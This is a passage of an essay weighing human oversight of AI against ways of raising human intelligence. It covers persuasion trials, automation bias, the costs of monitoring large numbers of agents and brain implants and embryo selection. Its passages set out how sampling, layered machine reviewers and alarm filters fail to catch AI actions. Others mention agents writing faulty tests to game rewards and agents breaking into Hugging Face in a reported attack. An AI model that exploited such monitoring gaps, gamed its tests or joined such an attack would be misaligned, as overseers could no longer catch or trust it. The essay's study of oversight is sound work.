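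Other Swedish research mostly supports this reading. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), studied 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 had run companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 per cent for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. But more than a hundred times as many men in managerial jobs had a better combination of these traits and did not run a large company during the seven years of the study. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large firms received.

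The scores do matter somewhat, since they rise with firm size. Dal Bó and colleagues also used a separate leadership score, which army psychologists assigned based on interviews. Academic economists and political scientists had high cognitive scores but some of the lowest leadership scores, while mayors, members of parliament and chief executives did better on leadership. So leaders do seem unusual, but in ways that intelligence tests measure poorly.

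The inference from these men to machines is much shakier. The data show whom firms and voters chose, not who would have done the job best. Barak and Edelman reply that firms paying such high salaries would probably have noticed if cleverer candidates did better. A greater problem is that the data cover only the narrow range of human ability. The army's top score of 9 includes everyone in the top 4 per cent. Running speed may have little to do with success among couriers on foot, but a van still changes the job completely. A machine that reads every document in a company overnight and attends all its meetings at once differs from a human executive by much more than a few points on a test.

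### The short-term premise since 2022

In 2022 reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, and Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect this to continue for long tasks. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance that a sequence of H steps earns any reward is

(1 − p)ᴴ.

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the attempt, about 37 per cent of 100-step attempts succeed, but only about one in 23,000 1,000-step attempts does. A system that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. Proponents of this argument therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short tasks.

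METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how this has turned out. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
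| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The increase amounts to at least eight doublings in three years. METR published the values for the three earliest models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last entry is weak evidence of how far beyond 16 hours the model could go. A 50 per cent success rate is too low for most unsupervised work.

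Long chains of action have been a smaller obstacle than Barak and Edelman expected. But METR's tasks have results that can be scored, so under Barak and Edelman's definition they are still short-term goals, however long they take. Nothing in the table shows that an AI can run a company for ten years. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years, but this extrapolates far beyond what METR can now measure.

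Barak and Edelman also argue that training on short-term rewards should not by itself produce long-term goals. They describe a program that writes software and earns a reward whenever the software passes its tests. If the program later writes the tests too, it could write one faulty test, accepting a low score on that task in order to collect high scores on many later ones. They call this worry unfounded because training rewarded each task separately.

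In the July attack on Hugging Face, however, some agents made a similar sacrifice by risking their own tasks to help the group. Barak and Edelman could reply that their argument doesn't apply to these agents, because training for collaboration may have rewarded something broader than success on one task. But if companies keep training models to work together, the argument will apply to fewer and fewer of the systems in use.

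### Persuasion

Leaders also have to persuade people, and Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence would help much with this. They gave the examples of persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. Four experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities have since tested AI against some very persuasive people.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time on average, and could win up to £1,000. Compared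 with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average improved by one point, which could have been due to chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

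Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made a much bigger difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human levels, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the experiments, persuasion depended more closely on the number of claims than on the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate.

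In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation by the same participants. The effects on political opinions also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4.

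These results count heavily against the comparison with the dog and the bone. They also suggest that a person who receives machine advice should get it in short messages, at a pace she can follow, and should not have to decide immediately afterwards. The experiments do not show whether a day's delay would be enough, because the follow-up came months later. They also did not test Barak and Edelman's contest directly, because participants had no AI adviser of their own to check the claims. Participants were talking to strangers about policies they had no responsibility for. An experienced official might be harder to persuade, though an AI optimised for acceptance might also apply more pressure.

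### How human-machine teams perform

Chess players were among the first to test teams of people and machines. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with their own computers. Skill at using the computers seemed to matter more than skill at chess.

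According to Barak and Edelman, teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a much stronger program from Google DeepMind, and presume that the human players would now be unnecessary. The lack of tournaments is indirect evidence for this, but a simple model shows why it is plausible.

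Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability a. Its human partner corrects a fraction c of its mistakes, but also spoils a fraction w of its right answers. The team is right with probability

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if

c/w > a/(1 − a).

If the machine is right 70 per cent of the time, a person reviewing its answers improves the results only if she is more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. A person whose ability never changes therefore goes from improving the results to making them worse as the machine improves.

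Experiments in many other fields fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. Where the AI was better, adding people made results worse by about half a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and results were more promising when people had to create something, such as a piece of writing.

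Most of those experiments used AI that is now old, and newer trials with doctors have had more varied results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for their reasoning, and those without it scored 74 per cent. Having GPT-4 available therefore gained the doctors almost nothing, even though GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors.

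In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), much the same research group tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions instead. This time GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level GPT-4 reached alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a more structured procedure. The clinician and the AI each gave an independent opinion, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, accuracy averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the clinician did, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using conventional resources. A good procedure can evidently recover much of the benefit that doctors miss when they simply have a chatbot available, but in this trial clinicians working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, which scored 90 per cent.

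All three trials used written cases and scored the average answer, which is the wrong measure for some kinds of oversight. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, one of which would cause £10 million of damage. A reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of catching the bad decision and needlessly blocks 1 per cent of the good ones, at a cost of £10,000 each. She lowers the average accuracy of the decisions, but she prevents £5 million of expected damage at a cost of about £1 million. The case for giving people a veto over dangerous actions is therefore much stronger than the case for having them amend every answer.

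### Automation bias and loss of skill

Reviewers tend to become less likely to catch a bad decision as the machine improves, because people check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence, including one's own judgement, conflicts with it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent.

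Training people to use AI does not necessarily stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model averaged 85 per cent, while those who received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases averaged 73 per cent.

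Some of this behaviour is a reasonable response to the work. If a machine makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends about 167 hours, or four working weeks, for every mistake she could find. Few people would stay alert that long, and a manager may well question the expense.

People can also lose the skill they need to check a machine's work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the specialists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After they began using AI for some patients, the rate in examinations without it was 22.4 per cent, an estimated drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

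This was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The data covered only about three months on either side of the change, which seems a short time for experts to lose a skill. The specialists may instead have paid less attention when they knew the machine was off. Either lost skill or reduced attention would be a problem if people are supposed to take over when a machine fails.

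### Information, time and a way to stop

To control an AI system, people need enough information to judge it, enough time to use that information, and a workable way to stop the system. An official title or a button marked "approve" does not give them that control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people and institutions can assess what AI systems can do, recognise dangerous processes and intervene in time.

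Decision-makers need information about what the machine did as well as what it recommends. Drexler suggests that AI tools could describe the likely consequences of research proposals for people, and that models of human concerns could direct people's limited attention to the parts that need it. Such tools might help a great deal with complex plans, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are poor at spotting inaccurate claims. Reviewers therefore also need evidence that the machine under review did not produce, such as records kept by separate software or measurements made by other people.

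Stopping a system takes time as well. Let d be the time needed to detect a problem, j the time to judge what to do about it and s the time for the stop to take effect. If the harm becomes irreversible after a time h, control requires

d + j + s < h.

When a program can transfer money in one second, people have no time to respond, so the check has to come before the transfer. Even in an incident that lasts for days, detection can be the slowest part of the response. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only a week after its agents had broken in, when even an instant off switch would have been too late.

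People must also be able to cope without a system after they switch it off. If a hospital's doctors have lost the skill to work without it, switching it off will harm patients, so managers will hesitate to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation need not mean a permanent loss of control if people keep real decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Each of these costs money to maintain, even while the system is working well.

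Time is the easiest condition to put into numbers. Anthropic gave a figure of 30,000 agents in September 2026. Assume that a person reviews each agent's work for two minutes every hour. The number of people reviewing at any moment would be

30,000 × 2 ÷ 60 = 1,000.

The agents can work nights and weekends, so the company would have to staff each of these posts 168 hours a week. With reviewers working 40 hours a week, it would need 4,200 of them, before allowing for holidays or breaks.

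The two-minute review is an assumption, and probably too short. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would read 480 words in that time, which is less than the length of two typical AI replies in the persuasion experiments. A programming agent can produce far more than that in an hour. A 20-minute review would occupy 10,000 people at once. Faster agents make the problem worse, as they do with the monitoring of AI research.

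A rich company could pay 4,200 reviewers. But the number of reviewers needed rises in proportion to the number of agents, and avoiding labour costs is one of the main reasons for using agents. Unless people's own thinking becomes much faster, companies will look for ways to review less.

### Reviewing less than everything

The simplest is to check a random sample. If people review 1 per cent of the work, ten of them can replace the 1,000. Let r be the share of actions that they review. If an agent repeats a harmful action k times, and reviewers always recognise it when they see it, the chance that they catch it at least once is

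1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

People who review a 1 per cent sample of actions have a 95 per cent chance of catching an action that occurs 300 times, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one that occurs once. Sampling is a good way to find common faults and estimate how often they happen. It gives almost no protection against a single disastrous act, and people may discover even repeated acts only after much of the damage is done.

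A company could instead have other machines do the reviewing. One machine reviewer might watch 100 agents, so 300 of them could watch all 30,000, and three supervising machines could watch the reviewers and report to a person. All the work would get some attention, but the person would see only what two layers of machines passed on. If each layer reports 90 per cent of the serious problems it receives, the person hears about 81 per cent of them. That figure assumes that the layers do not collude and that they miss different things, but copies of one model may miss the same things. The company saves labour but loses some of the independence that made human review valuable.

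In review by exception, people look only at cases that an automatic filter has flagged. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents submits one action an hour, and three of those 30,000 actions are dangerous. The filter flags 90 per cent of dangerous actions and 1 per cent of safe ones. Each hour, reviewers then receive about 300 false alarms and, on average, 2.7 dangerous actions. About ten people could check them all at two minutes each.

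The reviewers' work would be monotonous, since only about one alarm in 110 would be real. The radiologists' results suggest that wrong advice can easily sway people even when they are examining a case closely, and here the reviewers would learn on every shift that most alarms are false. Nobody would see the roughly seven dangerous actions a day that the filter missed. Reviewers would also lose touch with ordinary work, so they would find it harder to notice when something the filter accepts as normal has started to go wrong. The choice of what deserves human attention would have passed from the reviewers to the people who set up the filter, or to whatever machine trained it.

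Companies can combine these methods and spend most of their reviewers' time on irreversible actions. If one action in 100 is irreversible, the 30,000 agents produce 300 such actions an hour. A hundred people could divide these among themselves and spend 20 minutes on each before allowing it, while a few others sampled the rest. Some people would also have to keep doing the work without AI to maintain the reviewers' skills. This takes far less labour than reviewing everything and leaves reasonable time for the most important decisions. But it relies on someone sorting the actions correctly in advance, and an agent can sometimes reach an irreversible result through a series of steps that each looked easy to undo.

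## Raising human intelligence

A company would need fewer reviewers if each could think much faster, and they would catch more if they could understand harder things. Software can help people think, as the trials with doctors showed, but it leaves the brain as it is. Some supporters of augmentation want to change the brain itself by linking it to computers, choosing or altering people's genes, or copying it into a machine.

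### What brain implants read

When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the parts of the brain that control movement fire in a characteristic pattern, even if an injury stops the signal from reaching the hand. A brain-computer interface records some of this activity through electrodes, and software translates it into commands for a cursor, keyboard or robotic arm. Today's implants mostly detect attempted movements, including attempts to speak.

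A common test shows the user a grid of targets. If she makes C correct and W wrong selections among N targets in t seconds, her rate in bits per second is

(C − W) × log₂(N − 1) / t.

A person who correctly picks one of 1,025 squares every second scores 10 bits per second. In 2017, three participants in a Stanford study scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

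Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, gave its first patient an implant in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures. A healthy person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers. Some of the electrode threads in the first patient's brain slipped out of place, but the company says later changes gave 18 of the next 20 participants a better signal.

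In November 2026 Neuralink announced that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device. The company had more than 30 participants by then. The implant is still experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*), and the company did not say how large the trial would be. Academic groups are working on the same problem. Two paralysed people in the BrainGate research programme typed at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

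Other companies hope to avoid putting electrodes into the brain. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million. It plans to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules, and says it thinks about the work "in decades rather than years" (quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, 2026). An industry database, BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, lists the device as preclinical, with no published human data. Subsense, a start-up developing a nanoparticle interface, is still experimenting on mice, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

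Ultrasound could cover much more of the brain than electrodes can. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by another start-up, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. But Aleph's method measures blood flow, which responds to a burst of neural activity over several seconds. A map of blood flow may show roughly what someone is looking at, but decoding words from it would be slow.

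### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) is the main scientific challenge to hopes for faster minds. The two neuroscientists estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second.

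Slow fingers do not explain this. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which means he took in

65 / 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second

while his hands had almost nothing to do. Someone who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18.

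| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits per second is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the figure depends on how researchers count. If each typed letter counted as a free choice among 26, the typist's rate would be 47 bits per second. But the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so a factor of five hardly affects the gap between what the senses take in and what people do with it.

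Some scientists think the estimate leaves out too much. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025)). The implant maker Paradromics objects that even a simple sentence requires a speaker to coordinate more than 100 muscles. That matters a great deal to a patient who has lost the use of those muscles, but an overseer controls a machine through conscious judgements, which Zheng and Meister's figures describe fairly well.

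### Whether a faster link would speed up thinking

Suppose a reviewer spends 50 seconds deciding what to tell a machine and 10 seconds typing it. A perfect implant that removed the typing would make her 1.2 times as fast, or only 1.1 times as fast if she could already dictate the message in five seconds. The implant would greatly help someone who cannot move or speak, but nearly everyone else would gain little.

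Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a high-bandwidth link that lets people live in symbiosis with AI, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion". They think people feel they have many thoughts at once because they could have any one of many thoughts next. Even chess grandmasters, who would gain much from considering several lines of play at once, consider them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get round this limit.

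These measurements all come from people using their natural senses and muscles, so they do not rule out a faster stream of thought that an implant could read. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) leaves that possibility open but explains why more electrodes might not help much. An implant may record a vast amount of neural activity, but software can interpret only some of it, and the user can recognise and confirm only part of what the software finds. A word can be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, is reading it, or has just decided not to say it. An implant that transmitted all three would be faster but would no longer express what the person meant, which is essential when that person is approving a dangerous action.

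Device makers already report capacities well above the rates in the table. Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant in a benchmark test. Spare capacity can reduce errors and delays, but it cannot make a person form intentions faster. Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour seem to be limited to less than 50 bits per second.

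Implants can also write to the brain, by stimulating neurons with small electric currents. Doctors use stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and artificial touch signals have helped a paralysed man control a robotic arm. Some enthusiasts hope to upload skills this way. Jiang thinks this is unlikely for physical skills, because a pianist's ability depends on how her brain has adapted to her own hands through years of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas.

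Better memory may be a more realistic aim. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, while epilepsy patients looked at pictures. They then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on each patient's successful attempts, and memory scores rose by about a third. Unlike a faster cursor, this improved a mental ability. But the study was small, and its participants had a disease that often harms memory, so it is weak evidence about healthy people.

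### Merging with AI

People who hope to merge with AI think that a person linked closely enough to an AI system would share its abilities and keep pace as it improved, even if the brain itself did not become much better. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, with phones, search engines and social media. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* justifies funding the company more modestly, on the grounds that brain interfaces would let people express their intentions to AI more directly.

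The machine in such a pair may end up doing nearly all the thinking. If a person makes h judgements a second and the machine makes m, the person's share is

h / (h + m).

Suppose a person makes one judgement for every nine a machine makes. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, her share of the judgements falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and an implant that doubled her own speed would raise it only to about 0.2 per cent. A chip that can do useful reasoning for a brain could probably do it without one, so rivals would be tempted to leave the person out.

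Someone can control a system while doing only a small share of its thinking, just as a captain controls a ship while supplying very little of the power that moves it. At 10 bits per second, a person could in principle give 36 kilobytes of instructions in an eight-hour day, enough for a detailed policy document. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robot with a few words, such as a request for a sip of beer, if the robot could predict what she was likely to want. The fewer words she uses, the more the robot has to fill in. A merged system would therefore still face the alignment problem, because the machine's goals would have to lead it to fill the gaps as its user would.

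A two-way link also adds a danger that a keyboard does not have. Delivering suggestions directly to the brain would make it harder to limit the length and speed of messages, and those limits reduced AI's persuasiveness the most in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Developers could prevent the machine from stimulating the brain by building an implant that only reads, but the user would still have to learn what the machine was doing through her eyes and ears.

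### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods would change how well people think in the first place. In embryo selection, a couple using IVF has several embryos, a clinic reads their DNA, and the couple chooses partly by a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers derive the estimates from the DNA and test results of large numbers of people. The expected gain in IQ over a randomly chosen embryo is

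gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves that share because embryos with the same parents vary less than the whole population does.

For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If the score explains a tenth of the variation, the gain is

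1.54 × 15 × √0.05 ≈ 5.2 points.

That estimate is too optimistic, because some of the predictive power of polygenic scores comes from family circumstances rather than the child's own genes. Parents who carry variants associated with education may also earn more and buy more books. Their children do better partly for those reasons, but choosing one embryo over another doesn't change the parents' income or how many books they buy. In a 2019 study of twins, Selzam and colleagues found that scores for cognitive traits predicted differences between families about 60 per cent more strongly than differences within them. Dividing the gain by 1.6 to correct for this leaves about 3.2 points.

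| Embryos | E(n) | Simple estimate | After the family correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 points | 5.3 points |

Ten usable embryos is more than many couples get, and a hundred is far beyond ordinary IVF. If the best of ten embryos does not lead to a birth, the couple has to use the second best, whose expected score is 1.0 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54. Karavani and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2019, estimating a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect was offering embryo selection and claiming gains of more than six points. A gain of six points from ten embryos would require a score that explains about 14 per cent of the variation in IQ and loses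 no accuracy within families.

An average gain of three points would be hard to notice in any one child. Siblings' scores differ so much that the chosen child would outscore a random sibling only about 58 per cent of the time. The effect is easier to see at the top of the scale. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 135 people in 100,000 score above 145. Raising the average by three points would increase that to about 256. The extra 120 could be valuable researchers, but they would be roughly as able as today's best, and 100,000 families would have had to use the procedure.

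They would also take a long time to grow up. A child conceived in late 2026 would turn 18 in 2045 and might begin original research around 2050. If a clinic invented a much better score in 2035, children conceived using it would begin even later.

Repeated selection could in theory produce much larger gains. Scientists would turn cells from the highest-scoring embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them with those from other selected embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to be born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 130 IQ points if the genetic scores were very accurate. With scores as weak as today's, ten rounds would add perhaps 30 points at most, and less in practice, because each round reduces the variation that the scores can detect. Nobody yet has a safe way to carry out even one round in humans. Researchers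 have made mouse eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made egg-like cells from human skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

### Gene editing

Selection can use only the variants that the parents have, but editing could add others. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, so no couple has anything close to all the favourable ones. Breeders have moved traits in farm animals far outside their original range by accumulating variants with similarly small effects, which is the best evidence that the range of human intelligence could also be extended. It doesn't show how far the range could be extended, since breeding animals for one trait often harms their health.

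Many edits would be necessary. Suppose that each correct edit adds 0.2 points. A gain of 30 points takes 150 of them. But a genetic study often identifies only the neighbourhood of the variant that matters. If one edit in three hits the right one, an embryo needs 450. With a one in 1,000 chance of serious damage from each edit, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 36 per cent.

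Gene editing would have to become far more accurate before any responsible doctor could use it to raise intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited at a single gene. The edits did not match the natural variant he had meant to copy. A court later sent him to prison. Medical editing has progressed since then, and in 2025 American doctors treated a baby's rare liver disease with an editing drug they had designed for him alone.

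Editing genes in adults would avoid the 20-year wait for a child to grow up. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a reading list on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a 2023 analysis arguing that adults might significantly raise their intelligence by editing genes in their brain cells. The editing drug would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons, which is much harder than reaching the liver. Some variants probably also act while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult would be too late.

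### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would copy the structure of a particular person's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. The emulation could think as fast as the computer allowed, and an able researcher's emulation could be copied a thousand times. The online essay *Biological superintelligence* argues that if emulations and other minds built like human brains arrived before AGI, they would avoid the alignment and control problems entirely.

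In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Another team used the diagram to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. Scientists from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue in 2024, less than a millionth of a whole brain, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how strongly neurons affect each other and how they change with experience. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still cannot reproduce all of its behaviour.

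The essay also includes rough simulations that capture only enough of the brain's structure to behave intelligently. These would probably be easier to build than a faithful copy, but they could reproduce a person's reasoning without her conscience. Even a faithful copy would pose some of the same problems as a machine, since its owner could run it very fast and duplicate it as many times as the hardware allowed. Thousands of copies of one person would also share the same blind spots, as copies of one model do.

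### Researchers who could solve alignment

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a MIRI article on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for making people smarter mainly so that they can make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it. It says the alignment problem can be solved, but that today's researchers are not good enough to know when they have solved it. It compares the field to alchemy, in which able people repeatedly believed they had learned to make gold. An alchemist could survive his mistakes, but the article argues that humanity would not survive a failed attempt to align a superintelligence.

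A calculation shows why the ability to reject bad ideas matters so much here. Suppose that one proposal in 100 would work, and that researchers accept 90 per cent of the good proposals and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that an accepted proposal works is then

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 8 per cent.

If better researchers accepted only one bad proposal in 1,000, a proposal they accepted would have about a 90 per cent chance of being good, even if they found no more good ideas than before. MIRI hopes that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

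Advocates of augmenting people reject having AI do the alignment research instead. An AI able to solve a problem that the best humans can't would already be dangerous, and people would have no reliable way to check its answer. Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest have roughly the same emotions and social motives as everyone else. Other people can usually follow their reasoning and have some chance of telling who is kind. Smarter people might also be better at writing treaties and designing institutions, so they could reduce the danger even if they never solved alignment.

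The weakest step in the argument is from intelligence to good judgement. The genetic scores predict test results or years of schooling, not the ability to reject an attractive mistake. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability were no better at recognising their own biases, and were if anything slightly worse. Their subjects were within the ordinary range of ability and MIRI's argument concerns people well outside it, so the result does not refute that argument. But it is a reason to doubt that 30 more IQ points would by themselves reduce bad acceptances a hundredfold.

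This plan differs from merging with AI, which is supposed to let people keep up while AI development continues. Its proponents at MIRI say the plan cannot run alongside that development, because a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do the work. They therefore want governments to shut down frontier AI companies first. They are unsure whether enhancement would work at all, but think it deserves much more money and attention than it gets.

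### Whether smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner

Many very able people already work on making AI more powerful, and more of them might bring the danger closer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), addresses this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He begins with a reversal test, considering whether the risk would fall if people became less intelligent. He thinks it would not, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one for avoiding disaster. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk, but adds that this isn't really a proof.

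His first answer is open to dispute. A less intelligent humanity would be worse at controlling AI but would also take longer to build it, so the outcome depends on which kind of work benefits more from enhancement. Suppose dangerous AI needs 30 more years of work and alignment needs 60. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they take 15 and 30 years, and dangerous AI still arrives first. If it makes alignment research three times as fast and AI development only 1.25 times as fast, alignment takes 20 years and dangerous AI takes 24.

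Benson-Tilsen argues that raising human intelligence would help alignment more than AI capabilities. Developers can make AI more powerful by trial and error, since a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. An attempt to align a superintelligence has to work the first time, so it depends far more on thinking the problem through in advance. This is plausible, and recent AI progress has relied heavily on experiments with increasing computing power. However, better ideas speed up those experiments too, and companies pay very well for people who have them.

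He also expects enhancement to weaken the motives for building dangerous AI. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, the promise of cures would be a weaker excuse for taking the risk. Cleverer AI researchers might grasp the danger sooner, and others would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously more capable than themselves. He accepts that clever people can deceive themselves. Some people who consider AI extremely dangerous already build it, because they expect someone worse to do so if they stop. More intelligence would not remove that reason, because it comes from competition rather than a mistake about the technology.

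### Values and power

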